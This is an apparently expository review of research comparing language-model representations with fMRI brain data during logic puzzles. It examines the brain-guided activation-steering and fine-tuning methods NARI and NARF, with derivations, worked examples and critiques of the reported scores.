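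In the main reply, *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) accepts these findings but warns against extending them to the whole field. Nastase calls the critique of random splits "unequivocally correct" about certain errors, but lists many studies that held out continuous stretches of data or entirely new stories. Some results that failed in the reanalysis have held up elsewhere. Nastase cites an fMRI study of 100 people that found a link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity. The three reanalysed datasets are also small and use rather artificial texts. Hadidi and colleagues make the same reservation in the published paper. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had used random splits.

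Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, addresses the concern that the correlations between models and brains could arise because long lists of numbers can predict almost anything. The correlations remained after Parra reduced the number of dimensions and used new measures of similarity, and they were specific to models trained on human language. This makes a purely mathematical accident less likely, but leaves open which features of language produce the correlations.

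The criticism of random splits applies only weakly to the logic study. Its puzzles are self-contained, and each model received them one at a time, with no information about when a person had seen them. In the passage experiments, a model processed each sentence together with the earlier ones, which made its representations of neighbouring sentences similar. In the logic study, slow changes in the brain signal could improve a model's results only if similar puzzles also tended to be shown close together in time. The good results for middle layers match those from the sounder analyses, though the tasks differed.

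Hadidi and colleagues also found that taking the representation at the last token, as Xiao and colleagues did, gave the lowest scores for the passages. If that holds for logic puzzles, the true match could be stronger than reported. Xiao and colleagues chose units by comparing solving with reading, without using any brain data. Their main score therefore didn't depend on picking the layer that happened to predict the brain best, a common practice that makes results look slightly too good.

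The concern about simple features applies much more strongly here. The kind of puzzle is a simple feature, and it explains most of the headline score. For the 27%, Xiao and colleagues could have first fitted a formula with only the obvious properties of each puzzle, as Hadidi and colleagues did: its length, the presence of "not", the number of premises needed and the correct answer. Adding the language model would then show how much it contributes beyond those properties.

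The untrained models only partly replace this test. An untrained GPT2-XL carries information about sentence length and position because of how it marks positions and because Feghhi and colleagues summed its representations over all the words in a sentence. The models in the logic study mark positions differently, and the researchers used their representations only at the last token. An untrained model of this sort might score near zero even if brain responses depend on length or negation, because neither is easy to extract from its representations.

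Researchers also disagree about what a good score would prove. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers could check a model's layers against a known sequence of processing stages in the brain. Language researchers have no such reference, so they have no agreed criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. Deduction presents a similar problem, since researchers still disagree about which brain regions it uses.

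*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test for vision models. Very different models had looked equally brain-like under the usual scores. Under the new test, a model that matches one brain region must also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. These patterns were stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Xiao and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing three sets of regions, but they scored each set separately.

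### Same words, different meaning

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, October 2026) shows the same kind of drop as the one from 76% to 27%, in an experiment designed to look for it. The researchers scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, four times each. The sentences came in six families, and many sentences within a family used nearly the same words to describe different events. For example, in one sentence a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in another the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

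The researchers compared the models with brains using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two were in the brain and how similar they were in the model, then checked whether the two sets of similarities agreed. This method has the advantage of not fitting a formula from models to voxels, so a flexible formula cannot create a match.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every type of model showed a positive correlation with the brain's language regions. Transformers did no better than a simple average of word vectors, which ignores word order completely. Most pairs came from different families and had few words in common, so any model that registers words could tell them apart. The results changed when the researchers looked only at the 918 pairs within families:

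| Way of representing a sentence | Correlation with the brain, pairs within a family |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role in the event | 0.070 |

A negative value means that the sentences a model represented as most alike tended to be less alike in the brain. Transformers did better than the word average but worse than the two representations that explicitly record who did what to whom.

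The logic puzzles depend on the same distinction. "Ned is slower than Max" and "Max is slower than Ned" contain the same words, and solving a transitive puzzle requires telling them apart. If the overall pattern in a transformer depends mostly on which words are present, a match with the brain across varied material is weak evidence about how either one handles the order of Ned and Max.

The result does not show that transformers lack this information. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences within a family were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with human ratings. The brain measure may also miss part of what people understand, since people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the similarities in their brain responses for these pairs.

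*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* found that the overall pattern of activity in language models did not reflect who did what to whom, and that the signal was weak even in selected parts of that pattern. It was more reliable in many of the attention heads, the separate parts of an attention module that each gather a different kind of information from the text. This gives some support to Xiao and colleagues' decision to use attention outputs as well as layer outputs, and may partly explain why attention outputs scored slightly higher.

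### Reasoning models and brains during games

Two studies from May 2026 compared newer models with brains during a more active form of reasoning. Both used brain scans of 32 people learning unfamiliar video games, whose rules they had to discover by playing.

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they act, the largest with hundreds of billions of parameters. The models received the game as text, with objects identified only by colour, so they too had to work out the rules. The models' representations predicted brain activity about ten times better than those of systems trained on the games by trial and error. They also predicted it more than six times better than those of the same models with random parameters, so the models' design and size alone do not explain the advantage.

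In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) gave models images of the games and held out a complete scanning run for each test. The raw correlations were tiny: without any text instruction, a vision-language model averaged 0.029 over the whole surface of the brain, compared with 0.013 and 0.005 for two older kinds of game-playing system. The 0.08 in the logic study is not directly comparable with the 0.029, because it comes from voxels that the researchers had selected for their response to the task.

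Neither study found that the match comes from reasoning. Botos and colleagues changed the models' input and concluded that the match reflects how the model represents the current state of the game, rather than its planning or reasoning. Oota and colleagues found that, in one model that writes out its reasoning, representations taken from the written reasoning tended to match the brain less well than those taken from the chosen action.

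Likewise, a model and a person could represent the premises of a logic puzzle in similar ways, as a description of who is slower than whom, but reach the conclusion by quite different means. The reading-only condition that Xiao and colleagues used to choose units could help test this. If a model's representations predict brain activity just as well when the model only reads the premises, the match comes from understanding the text. If they predict it less well, solving the puzzle also contributes to the match.

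## How is a brain scan turned into a correction inside a model?

For their steering method, called NARI, Xiao and colleagues took the kind of formula they had used for the comparison and ran it backwards. They started from the gap between the predicted and measured voxel values for a puzzle and calculated how the model's numbers would have to change to narrow it.

### The map from model to brain

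The researchers fitted a separate ridge regression for each person, each layer and each of the two kinds of puzzle. Let x be the layer's attention output at the last token, and y the person's voxel values for the same puzzle. The predicted voxel values are:

ŷ = Wx + b

W is a table of weights with one row for each voxel and one column for each number in x. The intercept b is a list of constants, one for each voxel. NARI has a separate map for each layer it uses, each person and each kind of puzzle. In a model with 32 layers, it uses the middle 16, so ten people and two kinds of puzzle give 320 maps.

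Each map covers only one kind of puzzle, so NARI relies on the weaker match from the comparison, 27%. Each map was also fitted on only 34 or 36 puzzles, and the researchers do not describe holding any back for testing at this step. The map used to correct a puzzle was probably fitted on that puzzle too, so a successful correction is not evidence that the map would predict brain activity for a new puzzle.

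### From prediction error to direction

The next step is to choose a measure of similarity, S(Wx, y), between the predicted and measured patterns. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each number in x, how fast S rises as that number increases. Moving x slightly along the gradient makes the prediction more like the person's brain activity.

The simplest choice for S is minus half the squared prediction error, −½‖y − Wx‖². Its gradient is:

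∇ₓS = Wᵀ(y − Wx)

The part in brackets is the prediction error for each voxel. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts these errors into changes in the model's numbers. A number changes more if it has large weights for voxels whose predictions were far off.

By default the researchers used cosine similarity, which worked slightly better. It compares the proportions of two patterns and ignores their overall strength, so a pattern counts as identical to one with every value doubled. The gradient moves the predicted pattern towards the person's, leaving out any change that would only make the prediction stronger or weaker overall.

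Neither version involves the words "True" and "False" or the later layers that produce them. The researchers use the correct answer only to choose puzzles and people and to decide whether to stop. This makes NARI unusual, since the most direct way to correct a model would be to calculate which change makes the right word more likely.

The data that produced W also shape the direction. Let each row of Xc be the model's representation of one puzzle minus the average over all puzzles, and let Yc be the same for the brain. With λ as the ridge penalty and I as the identity matrix, the part of the gradient that contains the person's response to the puzzle is:

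Wᵀy = (XcᵀXc + λI)⁻¹ XcᵀYc y

Reading from the right, Yc y measures how closely the brain pattern for this puzzle resembles the pattern for every puzzle in the set. Xcᵀ then adds together the model's representations of those puzzles, weighted by that resemblance, and the first factor rescales the sum. Xiao and colleagues argue that using the brain data to set the weights gives some protection against noise, because random errors in single voxels partly cancel out when whole patterns are compared.

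It also limits what the brain data can add. With 36 puzzles, the gradient is always a combination of at most 35 independent directions, all of which come from differences the model already makes between puzzles. Replacing the brain data with random numbers would also produce a combination of these directions, so a control with random signals is essential.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer's list has only two numbers, x = (1, 1), and there are two voxels. The first voxel follows the first number exactly, and the second follows the second number at half strength. W is then a table with 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The person's measured pattern is y = (0, 1).

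| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern | Wx | (1, 0.5) |
| Error | y − Wx | (−1, 0.5) |
| Gradient | Wᵀ(y − Wx) | (−1, 0.25) |
| Plain step of 0.5 | 0.5 × gradient | (−0.5, 0.125) |
| Step after a length limit of 0.4 | step × 0.4 / 0.515 | (−0.388, 0.097) |

The correction should lower the model's first number and raise its second. The second voxel's error of 0.5 becomes a push of only 0.25, because the weight linking it to the model is 0.5. Without the limit, the step would be about 0.515 long. This is over the limit, so the step is shortened but keeps its direction. The representation ends up at about (0.612, 1.097), and the squared error falls from 1.25 to about 0.58.

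The step in this example is a fixed multiple of the gradient, but the study uses Adam, a standard optimizer that sets each number's step size based on that number's recent gradients. Adam's first step moves every number by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the two numbers here would move about equally far, one down and one up. The final correction can therefore point in a somewhat different direction from the gradient, including outside the 35 or so directions just described.

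### Why the intercept is left out

The researchers included b when they fitted the map, but left it out when they calculated the correction. The intercept makes up for a difference in averages:

b = ȳ − Wx̄

Here x̄ is the model's average representation over the puzzles and ȳ is the person's average brain response. If the researchers had kept b, the squared-error gradient would have been Wᵀ(y − Wx − b), so leaving b out adds Wᵀb to that expression.

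In the worked example, let b = (0.2, −0.1). The gradient is (−1.2, 0.3) with the intercept and (−1, 0.25) without it, so leaving the intercept out adds (0.2, −0.05) to the gradient.

With the intercept, the calculation compares how the brain state for a puzzle differs from the average brain state with how the model state for that puzzle differs from the average model state. Without the intercept, the correction also includes a shift between the average model state and the average brain state. Part of each correction is therefore the same for every puzzle of one kind, given the same person and layer.

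This derivation is exact for squared error. With cosine similarity, leaving out the intercept shifts the gradient in a similar way, but not by exactly Wᵀb. The researchers left it out because they found that this made corrections more successful.

### The search for a correction

For one puzzle and one person who solved it, NARI works as follows:

1. Run the model on the puzzle and record the attention outputs in the middle half of its layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through.
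2. In each of these layers, calculate the gradient and take a step with Adam.
3. If the total change in a layer is longer than ασ, shorten it to that length.
4. After every five steps, run the model with the changes added in all of these layers at once, and check its answer.
5. Stop as soon as the answer is correct. Otherwise continue, up to 200 steps.

The length σ measures how spread out a layer's representations are, as the root mean square of their distances from the average over all the puzzles. With α = 1, a correction can be about as long as this typical distance. The researchers went as high as α = 10, which can take a layer far outside its usual range. A correction that works at a small α is therefore much better evidence of a well-chosen direction than one that needs a large α.

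The limit applies to each layer separately, but the changes add up from layer to layer, so their combined effect on the model can be larger than the limit allows for any single layer.

The search ends when the model gets the answer right, even if its representation is still far from matching the person's brain activity. Most of the computation goes into the checks, because each check requires running the whole model, while calculating the gradient involves only W. Checking after every five of the 200 steps takes up to 40 runs for one person's recording, or up to 400 in total if all ten people solved the puzzle.

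### Where the idea of steering comes from

Xiao and colleagues largely followed earlier practice in adjusting attention outputs. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues used this approach to make models answer more truthfully when a question invites a popular misconception. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict, from the output of a single attention head, whether an answer was true. The best probe in LLaMA-7B was right 83.3% of the time, even though the model often gave false answers.

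Li and colleagues then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to those heads' outputs for each new token. Here θ is a fixed direction associated with true answers, σ is the spread of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. This raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% in the model Alpaca. NARI bases its limit on the same idea but measures σ over all dimensions together, so values of α in the two studies are not comparable.

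The choice of direction made a large difference. In LLaMA-7B, this score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction, and 42.3% with the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. Following the probe's direction amounts to one gradient step towards being classified as truthful. NARI works on the same principle, but it uses the map to a person's brain instead of a probe and takes many steps instead of one.

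In this comparison, a simple difference between averages did better than the gradient. Researchers can calculate such a difference for logic puzzles from a model's own right and wrong answers, without brain data. Xiao and colleagues compared NARI with random signals and random directions, but a direction calculated from the model's own answers would have been a harder test.

Steering with brain recordings is slightly older than NARI. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, to find directions related to properties of words. Adding one of these directions, linked to how common a word is, steered a small model called TinyLlama. NARI applies this kind of steering to reasoning, with a target for each puzzle.

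### One direction for new puzzles

For new puzzles, which have no brain recording, the researchers averaged the changes from all the successful corrections for each layer, keeping the two kinds of puzzle separate. They then added this general direction to the model's representations:

x′ = x + γ Δx̄

Here Δx̄ is the average change and γ sets its strength. The researchers tried ten values of γ for each model, from 0.1 to 1.0 for three models and from 0.02 to 0.2 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. They do not say whether they chose the best value on separate puzzles. If they used the test puzzles, the reported accuracy would be somewhat too high. Once γ is fixed, the method adds almost no computation when the model runs.

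Averaging the corrections removes whatever was specific to each puzzle, so the model receives the same correction whether the right answer is "True" or "False". If most of a model's mistakes come from accepting conclusions that do not follow, most of the successful corrections would change "True" to "False", and their average might simply make the model more likely to answer "False". That could raise accuracy on a balanced test without improving the model's deductions.

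In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect without brain data. They wanted to stop models from judging syllogisms by whether the conclusion sounds plausible. They used 2,400 training examples to compute a direction, the difference between a model's average representation when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding the direction generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones.

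A fixed push still raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama model from 58.2% to 73.6%, but it didn't help two models with 3 billion parameters. Valentino and colleagues then let the sign of the push depend on the argument. Their method finds the stored examples whose representations are most similar to that of the new argument, and adds or subtracts the direction according to the majority label among them. This raised the accuracy of one of those two models from 77.8% to 92.6%. A fixed push can therefore be much less effective than one whose sign varies, but the varying method required far more labelled examples than the 70 puzzles in the brain dataset.

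A method that steers towards a target can also adapt its change to each input without choosing between two signs. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs ordinary syllogisms with abstract versions and trains a small add-on to move the model's representations towards those of the abstract versions. The trained add-on can then calculate a separate change for each new syllogism. NARI has a separate target for each puzzle only while a brain recording is available, and it loses those separate targets when the researchers average the corrections.

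Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using Llama2-7B-Chat, a model also used in the brain study. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences that were averaged to make the steering vector pointed in similar directions. Even where a steering vector helped on average, it could have the opposite effect on some questions.

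NARI's corrections come from ten people whose brain responses to the puzzles differ in structure, and from searches that stop at different points. Measuring how similar the corrections' directions are would be an easy check, and might predict which models the general direction will help.

Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes similar variation between concepts, wordings, datasets and layers. Xiao and colleagues cite this instability as one possible reason why the general direction did not help two of their six models.

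The evidence for reasoning is more encouraging. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, derived directions from a model's own representations as it worked on a simple deduction task and on school mathematics problems. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, each direction improved performance on both tasks. On the mathematics problems, the direction from the deduction task helped almost as much as the one from mathematics. The directions may capture something general about solving problems, or the push may help in some less specific way.

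### Models that write out their reasoning

For the thinking model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the researchers calculated the gradient for each layer's representation, averaged over the written reasoning. They then added the resulting change at every token as the model wrote its reasoning again. They allowed at most 50 steps, or ten checks per recording, because the model has to rewrite all its reasoning for each check.

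The researchers computed the general direction by averaging only the smallest successful correction for each puzzle. They tried strengths from 0.5 to 5.0, much higher than for the other models.

Averaging over a whole piece of reasoning may weaken the signal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the best steering directions come from representations recorded just before a model produces the desired behaviour. Averaging mixes these with representations from many other moments. For ordinary models, NARI instead uses the last token of the input, which fits the paper's description.

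It is also harder to tell how a correction works in a model of this kind. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identified directions in DeepSeek-R1-Distill models that change how often a model backtracks or how much uncertainty it expresses. A correction based on brain data could therefore lead to the right answer by making the model check its work more often, without changing how it handles the premises. Counting how often the model reconsiders a step, with and without the correction, would help show whether this is happening.

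Other researchers have steered models only at selected points in their reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) worked with base models, which had no special training in reasoning. They pushed each one towards a particular kind of reasoning step only where its thinking counterpart would have chosen a different next token. When the thinking model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, steering about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics performance between the two versions. When the thinking model had been trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, as the model in the brain study was, steering closed only 11% of the gap.

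Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. NARI uses a single brain pattern that contains no information about when a correction is needed, so the model receives the same correction throughout its reasoning.

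## Does steering correct the models' answers?

Xiao and colleagues tested NARI on six models that made mistakes on both kinds of puzzle: Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-Instruct. They counted an error as corrected if the recording of at least one person who had solved that puzzle led the model to the right word. By this measure, NARI corrected 100% of the errors in all six models.

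This percentage is based on few errors. Llama2-7B-Chat, the weakest model, got 20 of the 70 puzzles wrong, so the six models made at most 120 errors in total.

### One person's recordings at a time

When steering used only one person's recordings, the success rate ranged from 52% to 86% across the ten people, and was below 60% for three of them. These rates are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the puzzles that the person solved and the model did not.

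The rise from these rates to 100% comes from having several attempts at each puzzle. If eight people solved a puzzle, and each of their recordings had a 52% chance of correcting the model independently of the others, all eight would fail only about 0.3% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because if one recording fails on a puzzle, others probably will too. A perfect score was therefore not guaranteed, but it adds little to the evidence from the single-person rates.

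People who were better at the puzzles tended to provide more effective recordings. The correlation between a person's accuracy on the puzzles and the success rate of steering with their recordings was 0.61 (p = 0.059), which would make sense if the recordings contained information about correct reasoning. However, this result depends heavily on two models: the correlation was 0.68 for Llama2-7B-Chat and 0.50 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but 0.09 for the other four models together.

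### What the 100% measures

Accuracy normally means the share of puzzles a model gets right without the answer key. NARI needs the answer key, so its 100% score is not an accuracy in this sense. The Jiqizhixin article on 网易 calls the score "error-correction coverage" (纠错覆盖), which is a fair description.

The stopping rule makes a large difference. A push that turns "False" into "True" counts as a success even if five more steps would have turned it back. Someone who didn't know the answer would have no reason to stop at that point.

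True-or-false puzzles also have only two possible answers, so any switch from a wrong answer is a correction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a case with more options, in which researchers tried to change a language model agent's next action. When they told the model to disregard reasoning that did not match, its action changed in 5.8% of cases, but it switched to the intended action in only 1.0%. Researchers cannot separate intended changes from other changes when a puzzle has only two answers.

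The same study gives a reason to take NARI's corrections seriously. The researchers could predict quite well from the model's representations how strongly it favored one action (a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data), but they could not reliably control the action by changing those representations. It was therefore not obvious that NARI's pushes would affect the answers. Random numbers put through the same search also corrected fewer errors than NARI did, especially when the allowed change was small, so disrupting the model doesn't seem to explain the result on its own.

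Xiao and colleagues reached 100% whether they changed the attention outputs or the layer outputs, so these scores cannot show which version of the method is better.

The researchers also plotted Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's representations of the puzzles before and after steering. Before steering, the puzzles with "True" and "False" answers were often mixed together. Afterwards, the puzzles that the model had got wrong had moved towards the region of correct answers. The plotted representations come from a layer three quarters of the way through the model, after the search had added pushes that it kept because they changed the answer, so this movement is not separate evidence that steering works.

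### Answers that were already correct

A developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to steer the model on every puzzle, which might turn some right answers into wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues' main experiment excluded puzzles that the model had already answered correctly.

The researchers imagine that models and people share a space of representations, in which a boundary separates correct answers to a puzzle from incorrect ones. If the model is wrong and the person is right, they are on opposite sides, and steering the model towards the person should move it across the boundary. If both are right, they are on the same side, but the person may be nearer to or further from the boundary than the model. Steering could then weaken the model's answer or strengthen it, and neither outcome would show whether the model and the brain share a space.

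The researchers also see little value in testing puzzles that the model got right and the person got wrong. Steering could make those answers wrong for trivial reasons, such as damage to the model's ability to process language.

The researchers also tested steering on answers that were already correct, using up to 50 steps instead of 200. The table gives the share of these answers that became wrong, averaged over the ten people.

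| Limit on the change (α) | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23.6% |
| 5 | 32.0% |
| 10 | 37.6% |

The researchers' argument is a good reason to start with the errors, but a weaker reason to disregard what happens to correct answers. If the boundary is flat, a straight path between two points on the same side never crosses it. Pushing a right answer towards a person who was also right could then make it wrong only if the push went too far, though it could make the answer less secure. People got about 14% of the puzzles wrong, so their mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 37.6%. Perhaps the pushes overshot, the boundary is not flat, or the map from model to brain is inaccurate. Any of these could also have produced some of the corrections.

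The concern about damage also applies to the main experiment. A model so damaged that it answered "True" or "False" at random would soon produce the right word if the researchers kept checking.

A rough calculation shows what might happen if someone steered a model on every puzzle. Let *a* be the share of puzzles that the model gets right at first, *f* the share of its errors that steering corrects, and *b* the share of its correct answers that steering spoils. Accuracy rises only if:

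f(1 − a) > b·a

At the largest limit, *b* is 0.376. Even if *f* were 0.86, the rate for the most effective person, a model would improve only if its initial accuracy were below about 70%. The weakest of the six models started at 71.4%, so all six would probably get worse. At the smallest limit, *b* is 0.016, and a model with an initial accuracy of 90% would improve if steering corrected more than about 14% of its errors. Gentle steering might therefore help even without the answer key. The calculation is approximate because the searches for corrections could run for more steps than the check on correct answers.

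The existing recordings would allow a better test. The ten people gave about 95 wrong answers between them, so many puzzles have recordings of both right and wrong judgements. Researchers could steer a model towards each type of recording for the same puzzle, using a fixed number of steps and no answer key. If the recordings contain information about the conclusion a person reached, the two types should affect the model's answer differently. Xiao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

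### One direction for new puzzles

Steering with the general direction, an average of the successful corrections, is a more demanding test because it requires neither a brain recording nor the correct answer for a new puzzle. On 1,600 new three-premise puzzles, it improved the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-Instruct, but not of Qwen2-7B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct. The preprint gives these accuracies only in charts.

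Xiao and colleagues suggest that two models did not improve because steering is generally unstable and because those models made too few errors to give a reliable average. The second explanation is plausible, and would mean the method helps least when a model is already good at the task.

### How the answer key shapes the general direction

The correct answers still affect the general direction, because the researchers averaged only the pushes that had produced them. This selection can create a useful direction even from noise. For one puzzle, let *g* be the direction, with length 1, that makes the right answer more likely. Let each push *d* be random, with the same spread σ in every direction, and let it succeed if its component along *g* is greater than a threshold *t*. The average of the successful pushes is then:

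E[d | g·d > t] = σ · φ(t/σ) / (1 − Φ(t/σ)) · g

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If *t* equals σ, the average push is about 1.5σ long and points exactly along *g*, because the parts of the pushes in other directions cancel out.

Given this calculation, better results on new puzzles are not enough to show what the brain data contributed, because the random directions that the researchers used for comparison on those puzzles had not gone through the same selection. The calculation doesn't show that the brain data were useless, since pushes based on them succeeded more often than random ones.

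The average may also do little more than make the models more likely to answer "False". For example, a model might accept 95% of the conclusions that follow and reject only 45% of those that don't, for an accuracy of 70% on a balanced test. Making "False" slightly more likely on every puzzle could change these rates to 84% and 70%, raising accuracy to 77%, although the model would be no better at telling the two kinds of conclusion apart. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind would show whether this happened.

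### Tuning and other limits

Moderate steering along the general direction typically raised accuracy, but steering too strongly lowered it. The best strength varied by model. The preprint describes separate validation puzzles only for the fine-tuning experiments, so the researchers may have used the test puzzles to choose the steering strength.

If the researchers chose the steering strength using the same puzzles they used to measure accuracy, the effect on the results was probably small. For a model with about 70% accuracy, the standard error on 1,600 puzzles is about 1.1 percentage points, so picking the best of the ten strengths they tried would add roughly two points at most. This could explain a small gain but not a large one. Picking the best strength can also hide harm, because steering at the weakest strengths changes very little. A model that shows no improvement at its best strength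 may get worse at others.

The method also requires knowing the kind of puzzle in advance, because it uses one direction for syllogistic puzzles and another for transitive ones. Identifying the kind is easy in this test, but wider use would require sorting the questions first, and the method has no direction for other kinds of reasoning.

The general direction gradually improved as the researchers added people, from one to ten. Starting with the people who did best on the puzzles worked slightly better, and adding the others afterwards did not make it worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the result does not depend on particular people. But adding people also supplies more successful pushes to average, so the improvement could come partly from the selection just described.

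NARI would need a prediction of how a person's brain would respond to each new puzzle in order to adapt the correction to that puzzle. Using the same model and the same map to make the prediction would not work, because the predicted and target patterns would be identical, leaving nothing to correct.

### A second set of scans

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with scans of 20 people from the Human Connectome Project. The participants saw two pairs of images and judged whether the lower pair differed in the same attribute (shape or texture) as the upper pair. The models received written descriptions instead, such as "shape is circle, texture is ring_dots".

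NARI corrected around 80% of the errors in five models. The researchers think the rate was lower because people saw pictures while the models read text. The search was also shorter, at most 50 steps, and each person had solved no more than 24 puzzles, which left less data for the map from model to brain. The search can therefore fail even when a puzzle has only two possible answers and recordings from about ten people on average.

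The general direction again carried over to new questions, this time about attributes such as color and artistic style. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on one set of puzzles, although the second test used the same selection of successful pushes.

### A model that writes out its reasoning

The researchers also tried NARI on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small thinking model. They report that NARI could change the model's written reasoning so that it reached the right conclusion, and that steering along a general direction improved results on new puzzles.

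Repeated checking is a greater concern for this model. The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so without steering, the model would write the same text each time. But even slight steering can change an early word, which may change everything after it. Each check is therefore partly a new attempt at the puzzle. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten checks with one person's recording would produce at least one right answer about 40% of the time, and a hundred checks with ten people's recordings would produce one more than 99% of the time.

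The improvement on new puzzles is better evidence, because the model does not get repeated attempts at them with someone checking the answer. But only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed this improvement, so it is weak evidence about larger thinking models.

### Computing cost

Correcting the 20 errors of Llama2-7B-Chat with ten people's recordings would take at most 8,000 runs of the model, at up to 40 runs for each recording. This is manageable because each run only has to produce one word. The thinking model needs fewer runs, but each one is much longer.

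The general direction requires this search only once, and Xiao and colleagues consider it cheap enough for real-time use after that.

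## Does training on brain signals help with new problems?

Steering with a general direction changes the model's internal states in the same way for every new puzzle of a given kind. Training could in principle do better because it changes how the model computes, so its effect can differ from puzzle to puzzle. Xiao and colleagues tested two forms of their training method, NARF. One trains the model towards the states already found through steering, and the other adds a term based on brain activity to ordinary training on labels.

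### Training towards the steered states

For each puzzle that a model had got wrong, NARI had produced up to ten successful corrections, one for each person who had solved the puzzle. The researchers took the smallest of these and trained the model to reach the corrected state without help. For the puzzles that the model had got right, they trained it to stay where it was. In each layer, training reduces this loss:

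L = Σ_wrong ½‖r − (r₀ + Δr)‖² + λ Σ_right ½‖r − r₀‖²

r is the model's current representation of a puzzle, r₀ is its representation before training, and Δr is the correction. "Wrong" and "right" refer to the model's original answers. The first sum is zero when the representation of every missed puzzle has reached its corrected state, and the second is zero when the representations of the puzzles the model already solved haven't changed. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training preserves these representations. The researchers set it to 1 for three models and 10 for two others.

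In the earlier worked example, steering moved a representation from (1, 1) to about (0.612, 1.097), a distance of 0.4. If that correction had succeeded, the puzzle would add half of 0.4², or 0.08, to the loss at the start of training. It would add less as the representation moved towards its target.

Training changes only the attention modules in the middle half of the layers. As with steering, the study uses the correct answers to choose which puzzles and corrections go into the loss, but the loss does not contain the answers themselves.

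The targets also differ slightly from the states that produced the right answers. During steering, a push in one layer changes what all later layers receive, so their attention outputs change even before they get their own push. Each training target is instead the layer's original output plus its push. A model could therefore match all its targets and still answer differently from the steered model.

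### Adding a brain term to label training

The combined method skips the search for corrections. The researchers fitted the maps from model to brain in advance, as they had for steering, and then trained each model on the sum of two losses:

L = CE + λ_b Σ_q (1/n_q) Σ_s Σ_l [−Sim(Wr, v)]

CE is the cross-entropy loss used in label training, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word. The rest is the brain term, which covers each puzzle *q* that the model got wrong, each of the n_q people *s* who solved it, and each middle layer *l*. Wr is the brain pattern predicted from the model's representation, and v is the pattern recorded from that person. The loss falls as the two patterns agree more closely.

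The weight λ_b was 0.1 for most models and 0.01 for the smallest. A weight of 0.1 is substantial. In a model with 32 layers, the sum covers 16, so raising the cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5 in each of those 16 would lower the loss by 0.8 per puzzle. By comparison, going from a 50/50 guess to near certainty about the answer lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.7.

The brain term applies to very few puzzles in the strongest models. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct originally missed two of the 70 puzzles, so it had brain targets for at most two at the start of training. Llama2-7B-Chat, by comparison, originally missed 20. The labels cover all 70 puzzles for both models.

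The researchers did this training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They attached the added parameters to the attention modules of the same middle layers. For the baseline, label training, they used the same settings but set λ_b to zero.

### When to stop training

A model trained for too long on 70 puzzles may start to memorise them. The researchers therefore saved the model at intervals, tested each version on separate validation puzzles, and kept the most accurate one. They tested the model after every tenth pass through the training puzzles for NARF alone and after every pass for the combined method. Most models made 100 passes, but the two largest made 50 in the combined training.

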